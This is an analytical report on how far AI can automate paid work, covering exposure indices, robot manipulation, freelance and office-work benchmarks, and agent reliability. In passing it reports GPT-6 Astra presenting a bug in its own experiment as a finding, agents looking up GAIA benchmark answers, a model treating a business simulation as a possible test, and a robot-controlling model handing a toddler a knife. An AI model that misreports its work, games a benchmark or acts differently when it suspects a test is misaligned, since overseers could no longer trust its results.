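- **Tacit knowledge (TK):** 2 if the task needs little of it, and 0 if it needs years of experience.
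- **Data abundance (DA):** 2 if many digital examples of the task exist.
- **Algorithmic efficiency gap (AG):** 2 if the human brain has little natural advantage, as in writing software documentation, and 0 if it has a large one, as in repairing plumbing.

A task's score is (PV + TK + DA + AG)/4. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double. For example, an occupation with one core task at 1.5 and one minor task at 0.5 would score (2 × 1.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 1.17.

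Management, science and engineering were the most exposed fields, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. Among occupations, online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked near the top, and riggers and power-line installers near the bottom. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. The scores correlated at 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' 2024 index, but negatively with several indices from before the era of language models, including Frey and Osborne's from 2017.

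The correlation of 0.72 is weaker support than it seems, since Eloundou and colleagues also used a language model to rate tasks from the same database. Schaal did not check his scores against human raters. He acknowledges that the examples in his instructions to the models may have influenced the results, and that one of the three models rated only about 60 percent of the tasks. He also treats the match between his results and Erdil's predictions as evidence for the theory, but he told the models to score tasks by the theory's own factors, so some agreement was inevitable.

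Two of the factors do not quite measure what the theory describes. Schaal's example of a task with low variance is drawing blood, which trained staff all do about equally well. But evolution did not prepare anyone to draw blood, and staff more likely perform alike because training brings everyone up to the same standard. In his instructions, Schaal also treats tacit knowledge as something senior professionals have and entry-level workers lack. By that definition, folding a shirt requires almost no tacit knowledge, although few people could explain how they do it. Senior people usually earn more, so the definition probably explains some of his finding that better-paid workers have more tacit knowledge.

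The equal weighting is also questionable. A task that scores 2 on three factors and 0 on the fourth averages 1.5, so it looks highly automatable even if the fourth factor alone would stop a machine from doing it.

Still, Schaal may be right that know-how protects experienced workers. He cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. They suggest that older colleagues have know-how that a model could not learn from text. If so, employers could later run short of it, because people acquire this know-how in junior jobs. Schaal cites an estimate by the economist Enrique Ide that losing these opportunities to learn could lower productivity growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points.

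### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

If Moravec was right, robots should take over manual work late, but roboticists disagree about how late. Scientific American contrasts two forecasts. In March 2025, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, called humanoid robots "a few-years-away problem". Six months later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Huang sells chips to robot companies. Brooks, whose earlier companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, now sells warehouse robots on wheels, and investors have asked him why he makes them when humanoids are coming.

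Figure and Tesla plan to train their humanoid robots largely on video of people using their hands. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that video is the wrong data. He accepts that learning from examples transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language processing, but says that in each case engineers could build on older technology for recording what people perceive. Telephone engineers, for instance, had already worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

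Touch is also complicated. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, though she could see well and still had feeling in the rest of her hand.

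Brooks argues convincingly that video of hands lacks essential information, but robots may still be able to get it in another way, for example by practising with their own sensors. He describes an experiment at MIT in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand with touch sensors, so that the system records touch along with movement. He adds that most robot learning aims to link sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

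Driving is the physical skill in which machines have advanced furthest. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and Brooks himself writes that people have come to expect human-level city driving from them. But driving suits machines unusually well. A car has only a few controls, its sensors record nearly everything a driver would need to know, and the aim is to avoid touching anything. Driverless taxis also still need some human workers. Waymo employs people who advise its cars remotely when the software has trouble interpreting something on the road.

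### Language models that control robots

In 2026 researchers made rapid progress with an approach Brooks had not discussed. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) describes a system, built at Apple, that connects general-purpose AI models to robot arms without training the models on demonstrations. The model receives camera images, writes code to move the arm, and revises its plan after seeing the result of each movement. On twelve tasks with a physical arm, such as nesting cups and pushing cubes into a row with a spatula, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials. Two leading systems built specifically for robots succeeded in 49 and 30.

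The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers let their own system recover when a collision stopped the arm but ended the other systems' trials at that point. Without this advantage, their system succeeded in 94 trials, still far ahead of the others. It was also very slow. Successful trials took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds of waiting for the model to reason. Putting a Rubik's cube next to a bowl took 94 seconds, compared with 20 for the better of the specialised systems. Bagherieh and colleagues say their approach is not yet practical.

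The system also found solutions that nobody had programmed. When a bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip, the robot slid a plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. In another task, an upper shelf outside the cameras' view blocked the arm. The model compared the arm's actual position with the intended one, which is a very crude substitute for touch but was enough for it to infer that the shelf was there and change its approach.

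These results do not refute Brooks. The arm had a two-fingered gripper, a 1960s design, and none of the tasks resembled buttoning a shirt. But the results weaken the assumption that manual work is safe until robots have hands and skin like ours, because much of that work consists of picking things up and putting them somewhere else. They also make Moravec's paradox a less reliable guide to the future. On a set of 120 simulated tasks, the same system succeeded 35.2 percent of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.8 percent with Opus 5.5, released less than a year later. Neither version had any training on those tasks, so better general-purpose models evidently made better robot controllers. Schaal's index was meant to remain valid as AI improves, and it would not if the gap in physical skill closed this quickly.

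Anthropic makes similar claims for a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), which reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". A longer passage, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi, describes "substantial advances in controlling physical robots", including on tasks for which the model had no explicit training. A video shows the robots solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture, but it does not establish how often they fail.

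*RoboDojo* (2026) introduced a benchmark with simulated and physical tests. Anthropic used the simulated tests, in which a model controls a two-armed robot from camera images. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *不调用图像模型，Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 用 Python 代码模拟真实画笔作画* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically for robots, though one on the public leaderboard that month had a higher score of 68.9 percent.

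The AI researcher Aris Zhu got a different result in an informal test on a physical arm. Both models tried to paint Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and Astra painted faster. Only Astra managed to stand a domino on end, by loosening the gripper slowly so that the domino swung upright under its own weight. One person's experiment can't settle which model is better, but it is a reason not to assume that a large lead in simulation will carry over to a real arm. In June 2026, Anthropic had itself reported that its latest models struggled to make a robot dog move a beach ball precisely.

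Models also have trouble understanding where they are and what is around them. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. In the simulations, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not the rates to expect in a home. But the difference between the two versions fits Dreyfus's argument. Whoever writes a description has already picked out what matters, such as the toddler and the knife, while a robot has to notice them itself.

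### Learning on the job

Many office jobs require no dexterity, but almost all require people to learn as they go. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models' inability to do this is their main weakness as workers. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get models to help with tasks such as editing transcripts. They did a passable job from the start but didn't improve with his feedback, whereas an employee remembers corrections, works out why something failed and gradually learns what the boss wants. A model can use a correction during a conversation, but the correction doesn't change its weights (the numbers adjusted in training), so the next conversation starts from scratch.

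Patel argues that better instructions cannot replace practice. He compares improving an AI's instructions to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt. After every failure, the teacher writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student. Patel says no student would ever learn to play that way. Polanyi made the same point about riding a bicycle. Even so, Patel thought there was an even chance that by 2032 an AI would learn office work on the job as easily as a person does.

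The experiments at Apple come close to testing the saxophone example. Bagherieh and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a folder it could read at the start of each attempt at a RoboDojo task. After every batch of four attempts, one copy of the model reviewed the records, learned which attempts had succeeded, and revised the folder's notes and code. The model's weights never changed, so each attempt was like a new student with the previous students' notes. The success rate on new arrangements of the same tasks rose from 26.4 percent to 84.1 percent.

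One task involved standing a mahjong tile upright at the end of a row. The model's instructions did not say that the tile also had to be the right way up. The model compared the last images of a successful attempt and a failed one, and found that the tile's red symbol was at the bottom in the successful attempt and at the top in the failed one. It traced the difference to which end the robot had picked the tile up by, and recorded this. After another round of practice and another correction, the success rate on new arrangements rose from 10 percent to 100 percent.

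Written notes worked much better here than we would expect from Patel's example, and anyone can copy them, which is not true of human experience. Haiku 5.5 reached only 19.8 percent after its own practice but 42.7 percent with the folder Opus 5.5 had written. If a machine in one warehouse learned a skill this way, the company could copy it to every other warehouse the same day.

However, the conditions were much easier than those in most jobs. The simulator reported after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and the model could practise a task up to 48 times without breaking anything. The researchers also repeated the whole practice five times for each task and kept the most successful run, so a single task could involve up to 240 attempts. In a second experiment, which was closer to ordinary work, the model attempted each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, and kept only general lessons.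 Success across all the tasks then rose to 57.6 percent, with most of the improvement coming from the first ten tasks. That is a large gain from little experience, although the researchers ran this experiment only once and in one order.

Other researchers have begun to measure learning as well as initial skill. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controls a simulated humanoid and practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times. It then does the tasks in rooms it has not seen, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice.

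There is less evidence that notes are enough over months of office work, where feedback is often late or ambiguous. Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending business for a year. According to Andon Labs, whose findings Mowshowitz quotes, Fable 5.2 struggled with memory and paid 40 percent more for its stock, although it also treated the simulation as a possible test and took few risks. The same model made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, but these come with a brief and end on delivery. To test Patel's claim properly, a firm would have to give a model and a new hire the same job for six months, with the same colleagues and occasional feedback, and compare how much each improved.

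## How much paid work can AI now finish without human help?

Short of such a six-month trial, the closest evidence comes from tests that give AI systems work people already do for pay. One is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, put together with the data company Scale AI. The best AI system finished 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard in October 2025, and the best score had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. People who doubt that AI will replace workers can point out that it still failed at about five projects in six, though others can cite the sixfold rise in about eight months as a reason to expect that it will.

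### The projects and the judges

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that would not suit a standard test, including physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also dropped back-end development (building the parts of a website that visitors don't see) because judges could not easily assess it in a web browser. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects also involve no direct contact with clients, which rules out customer service and tutoring. The final set covers 23 categories, and much of it is design, video, audio, architecture and 3D modelling, with some data analysis and web applications.

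Most of the projects came from experienced freelancers, who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. A project consists of the brief, any files needed for the work, and what the freelancer delivered. The freelancers reported that the projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, but a few very large projects raise these figures. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

The AI system receives the brief and the files and works alone. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. They score it 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work did, and 3 if it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still look unprofessional.

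Three people judge each project and the majority decides. Scale Labs reports that the judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because nearly all the work is bad, and judges who rejected everything would always agree. Borderline cases, which are harder to agree on, will become more common as AI improves.

The automation rate also treats a $50 project and a $10,000 project alike. To measure money saved, Mazeika and colleagues define "autoflation" as

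1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H,

where H is the freelancer's price for a project and A is the cost of the cheapest AI system that completes it. If no system does, A is infinite and the client pays the freelancer. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and AI can do only the first, for $10. The automation rate is 33 percent, but the total bill falls from $1,000 to $910, a saving of 9 percent. The formula assumes that the client knows which projects the AI got right, and leaves out the cost of checking.

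### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

At the launch, the best system was an AI agent called Manus, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 1.7 percent. According to Scale Labs, 45.6 percent of the failed projects were poor in quality, sometimes childlike, and 35.7 percent were incomplete, such as a video that ended early. Others contained corrupt files or showed a house whose design changed between views. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

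Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores for three newer models: 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. The previous leader, Opus 4.6, had scored 4.2 percent. Fable 5's first score, 16.1 percent, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the judges could finish, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6 percent.

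Scale Labs gives no margins of error, but if the 240 projects were a random sample, the standard error of Fable 5's score would be √(0.158 × 0.842 / 240), or about 2.4 percentage points. The true rate would then probably lie between 11 and 20 percent, clearly above 2.5 percent. With so few successes, the gap of about five projects between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could be luck.

Part of the rise came from giving the newer models more time, money and tools. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first systems had one hour per project, a spending limit of $30 and little relevant software. The three newer models had up to 24 hours, a limit of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip when they needed one. A second AI agent also inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would,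 and the first agent revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out.

These changes probably don't explain most of the rise. Brand and Burnham say that the Center and Scale AI had already extended the time limit and added software before they tested Opus 4.5, which still scored less than 4 percent. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same software, and Fable 5 scored almost twice as high. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but mainly because the same amount of text costs more with it. To properly separate the effect of these changes from that of better models, the Center would have to run an old model under the new conditions.

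The larger budgets affect whether AI is cheaper. If every project had used Fable 5's full $150 budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's price, because only about one in six attempts was acceptable. The real cost was lower, since the Center chose limits that few projects would reach. Prices are also falling. Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI claims that its GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on another test of professional work at about 5 percent of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

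### When AI judges the work

In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it made it with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

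A judge who looked only at the picture would have missed this, and the Center found that AI judges miss a great deal. It built one that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned the judge on four earlier models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human judges' 3.3 percent. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
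|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted two to three times as much of their work as it should have. The Center says this is because judging a project properly requires operating professional software, which current agents do worst, so the judge has the same weakness as the models it evaluates.

AI's failure to catch bad work matters as much as the low scores, because fully replacing a worker includes checking and correcting the work. A client who used AI for both the work and the checking would have paid for many bad projects. The failure is also a reason to distrust high scores on other tests of open-ended work that an AI system judged.

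### Long projects and short ones

Many researchers measure AI's progress by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. This works when longer tasks are harder for AI, as they tend to be in programming. If that were true of all work, AI would take over hour-long tasks, then day-long ones, and so on, and researchers could estimate when it would take over each kind of work.

The Center found that success rates on the index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current models couldn't transcribe music or play-test a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours.

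Brand and Burnham, who looked at the ten public projects, suggest a reason: many take people a long time because they involve fiddly detail. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five short animations of them. A project like this takes a person a long time because of the manual work, which software may do quickly or not at all. Programming projects are more often long because each step depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake spoils the later steps.

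Fable 5 completed fewer than 40 projects, so splitting them by length leaves only a handful of successes in each group, and a moderate effect of length could easily be hidden. Still, the results don't support the idea that long projects are safe from automation because they are long. They also give no reason to think that progress in programming will carry over to music or architecture on the same schedule.

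### Epoch's own office work

The projects on the index are ready for someone to start. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models on some of its own work, which is less tidy. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave the best available agents three tasks that people at Epoch had done. The agents failed all three, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

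Epoch later expanded the experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports, which cover tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant background themselves and use the same kinds of tools as the staff. Epoch marks the results against a list of things it would expect from an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the items on average. Only a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over.

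Hong and her co-authors say that if an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, they would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. The items that a model misses may be the ones that matter most. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Most of the experiment may have been competent, but its main conclusion was wrong, and a reader who trusted it would have been worse off than with no experiment.

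The remaining 35 percent of the work is probably harder than the first 65, so AI may be less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's charts and still produced one so crowded that it was hard to read.

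The rubric score can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a task has ten items and a model meets each with the same probability p, independently of the rest. It then completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰, which is about 1 percent when p is 65 percent, 35 percent when p is 90 percent, and 90 percent when p is 99 percent. Real items are not independent or equally hard, but the general pattern still holds. A model can improve steadily for years while almost none of its work is usable, and then become usable quite suddenly.

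This has already happened with one task. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to show what AI can't yet do. But if Epoch removes each task as soon as AI masters it, the average score on the remaining tasks could stay below 100 percent indefinitely, even while AI took over more and more of the organisation's work. The number of tasks removed would then be more informative than the average.

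Newer models have not changed the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many other tests. However, Epoch is a single employer and much of its work is original research, so its results may not apply to an insurance office.

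### Tests that AI nearly passes

AI does far better on some tests of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts in each occupation devised the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

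By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60 percent of these comparisons and tied 14 percent. To see how good that is, consider two equally skilled people whose work ties in a fraction t of cases. Each wins half of the rest, so each wins or ties in

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

of all cases. With t at 0.14, this comes to 57 percent. The model's 74 percent was well above that, so the judges preferred its work to the professionals' more often than not. OpenAI has since tested its models on a harder internal successor, GDPval v2, and IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra did. This gain comes from the company that made both the model and the test.

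GDPval tests individual tasks, not whole jobs, so AI's high scores on account managers' tasks in early 2026 don't show that it could replace account managers. Brand and Burnham explain that each task comes with clear instructions and all the files the model needs, though it may have to search the web. Nobody asks the model a follow-up question or changes the request halfway through, and it doesn't have to know the company's policies or what the customer was promised last year. They expect AI that scores well on such tests to change office jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, where people now spend less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. Mazeika and colleagues similarly read GDPval as evidence that AI can help professionals a great deal.

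The same criticism applies to the Remote Labor Index. The freelancers who had already finished the work supplied the briefs, so the briefs contain everything needed. In practice, finding out what the client wants can take a good part of a freelancer's time. Brand and Burnham think such complete briefs are less unrealistic for freelance projects than for office work, because a freelancer usually knows little about the client's business.

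Scores fall when a model has to find the relevant information for itself, though the tests differ in other ways. APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, consists of tasks for investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks take an expert only about two hours, but the model has to search folders that include duplicate files and unfinished work for other clients. The best score in February 2026 was 30 percent. Mercor had used AI models to help make the tasks harder, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the cluttered folders.

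GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, includes a task that gives the model about 2,000 files to search in a mock private equity deal. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model completed 12 percent of the test, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters that block some biology and cybersecurity requests lowered some scores.

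SemiAnalysis says in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) that it deliberately chose fields in which the most powerful models would be worth their price, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. A score of 12 percent on tasks like these is weak evidence of how AI would do at ordinary clerical work. The percentages from different tests cannot be compared directly, and none of them measures the share of the economy that AI can automate.

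### What score would count against the sceptic?

The strongest evidence for the sceptics is that AI fails at most of the Remote Labor Index, even though the test leaves out difficult parts of work such as talking to clients, doing physical tasks and waiting to see whether the work succeeded. Freelancers have to deal with at least some of these, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could do a freelancer's job.

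But the choice of projects also makes AI look worse than it would in many offices. The index has no back-end programming and many projects involving sound, video and 3D shapes, which models handle much worse than text and code. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, argues in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models are "almost" AGI, by which he means AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do on a computer. He notes that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. His evidence is a set of impressive demonstrations. In one, he asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year, and it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to find sales leads, though it is unclear whether anyone will pay for the leads.

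The speed of the rise is harder for a sceptic to dismiss than any single score. A percentage cannot keep growing sixfold, so it helps to track the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which have no upper limit. Between October 2025 and July 2026 the best system's odds rose from about 0.026 to 0.188, a factor of 7.3. Two more increases of the same size would bring the automation rate to 58 percent and then 91 percent, by late 2027 if each took eight months. This is only an illustration, because it uses two points and some of the rise between them came from bigger budgets and better software. Progress could also slow once AI has done the easier projects. But anyone confident that the score will stay low needs a reason, other than the low scores of 2025, to expect such a slowdown.

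A fair test of the sceptic's claim would compare AI's score with that of a second freelancer, who would also fall short of 100 percent because judges would sometimes prefer the first freelancer's work. The Center could measure this by paying other freelancers to repeat some of the projects. AI would be as good as a professional at self-contained remote work if human judges gave it the same score as these freelancers on projects that nobody had used before. It would have to match them on the expensive projects and in every category, since an average could hide an inability to handle sound or architecture. On Epoch's tasks, the equivalent would be for AI to meet every item in nearly all attempts, including on the open-ended tasks, and for Epoch to stop reviewing its work.

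Sceptics who think that present methods cannot match a second freelancer should say so now, before the scores arrive. If the best models stalled far below that level for several years, despite larger budgets, that would support the sceptics. If AI passed, they could still reply that Mazeika and colleagues left out client contact and physical work from the start. That reply would be legitimate, but much narrower than their original claim, because a studio that needed people only to talk to clients could manage with far fewer of them.

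## Why is being right most of the time not enough to remove the human?

Suppose an AI system handles a company's refund requests and gets 95 percent of them right. Someone still has to find the other 5 percent, and if the wrong decisions look just like the right ones, that person has to check every decision. Scores like those on the Remote Labor Index measure how often a system succeeds, but not whether it fails on the same cases each time, whether it gives any warning, or how much damage its mistakes do. A firm needs to know all of this before it can let the system run unsupervised.

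Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, think this gap between capability and reliability may be one reason AI has changed the labour market so slowly. In July 2026 Narayanan gave a keynote lecture at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, where his group's measurements of reliability also appeared. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that the normal-technology view is correct unless progress takes a sudden leap.

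### Four parts of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow their definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car safety. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics.

Consistency mainly measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both be right 80 percent of the time and have different scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one with an 80 percent chance of success on every task scores 0.36. A firm could give the first agent the 80 tasks it can do and keep people on the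 other 20, but the second could fail on any task. Other metrics measure whether the agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy. The changes are faults in its tools, new data formats and instructions reworded to mean the same thing. Predictability concerns the agent's confidence in its work. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks it is 80 percent confident about. An agent discriminates well if it is more confident about its successes than its failures. The discrimination score is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

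To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. They leave safety out of the overall score, which averages the other three parts, because an average would hide rare disasters.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The 165 tasks from GAIA require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions, and again with rewordings, tool faults and altered formats.

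### What the agents scored

Accuracy on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranges from 16.7 to 80 percent across agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately over two years on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The raw scores somewhat exaggerate how far reliability lags behind accuracy. An agent that nearly always fails is very consistent, so even the weakest agent gets a respectable reliability score. Measured by how far agents fall short of perfection, the lowest error rate is 76 percent below the highest, while the smallest shortfall in reliability is only 58 percent below the largest.

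The results for discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes, matter most for replacing workers. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in finding its mistakes. No agent scored above 0.75. Calibration has improved in recent models, but a manager who knows that an agent is right 80 percent of the time still has to check everything if they can't tell which answers are wrong.

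The agents handled broken tools well but reworded instructions less well. For the agent with the highest overall reliability, injected faults made no difference, while rewording the instructions reduced its successes by about 16 percent. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Newer models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

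Some of the early figures were too pessimistic. In February 2026, *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported consistency scores of 30 to 75 percent. Four readers then pointed out that the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results. The corrected version, which also includes newer models, reports scores of 55 to 87 percent. The group also found that agents could look up some of the answers to the GAIA benchmark, and blocked this.

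The study uses only two sets of tasks, which is a narrow basis for a claim about work in general, and it includes none of the models released since mid-2026, such as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A critic could also object that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but they think agents working alone in high-stakes settings need between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

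### How errors add up

Passing a test once is much easier than passing it every time. An agent with a 60 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only an 8 percent chance of succeeding in all five. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that companies need agents that succeed every time, on long tasks as well as short ones.

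On a long task an agent has to get every step right, just as a model has to meet every item on Epoch's lists, so with n steps at probability p each it succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps,

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 and 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98.

If a task has 20 independent steps that must all be right, an agent that is right 99 percent of the time at each step fails at almost one task in five. To succeed at 99 percent of these tasks, it would have to be right about 99.95 percent of the time at each step.

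This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Independence is close to the worst case. An agent that is wrong 1 percent of the time at each step completes 99 percent of the tasks if all its errors fall in the same few attempts, because it misread the instructions in those. It completes 80 percent if no two errors fall in the same attempt.

Recovering from mistakes makes more difference. If the agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do harm, the error rate at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). With p at 99 percent, an agent that repairs half its mistakes completes 90 percent of the 20-step tasks. One that repairs nine in ten completes 98 percent, the same as an agent that is right 99.9 percent of the time and repairs nothing. But an agent that reviews its own work can also spoil correct steps. If the second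 agent spoiled one correct step in 200, its completion rate would fall from 98 percent to 89 percent.

How well an agent can repair its mistakes depends on the work. A programmer's agent can run the code and see an error message, and the robot system at Apple checked new camera images after every movement. An agent that refunds the wrong amount gets no such signal. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that engineers also measure how well any system that acts on the world can recover from mistakes.

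### When is it worth paying for a check?

Whether an error rate is low enough depends on costs. In an invented example, a person does a task perfectly for $100, while AI does it for $5 and is right with probability p. A human check costs $30 and catches every error, and the person redoes each failed task for $100. An uncaught error costs $5,000.

With a check, the average cost of a task is

5 + 30 + 100(1 − p) = 135 − 100p,

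which is less than $100 whenever p is above 0.35. The firm saves money even if the AI is wrong almost two-thirds of the time. Without a check, the average cost is 5 + 5,000(1 − p). Dropping the check pays only if

5 + 5,000(1 − p) < 35 + 100(1 − p), or 1 − p < 30/4,900,

so the AI must be right more than about 99.4 percent of the time. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time costs $45 a task with a check and $505 without one. Coding assistants could therefore become popular while they were still making many mistakes, because a programmer reviews what they write.

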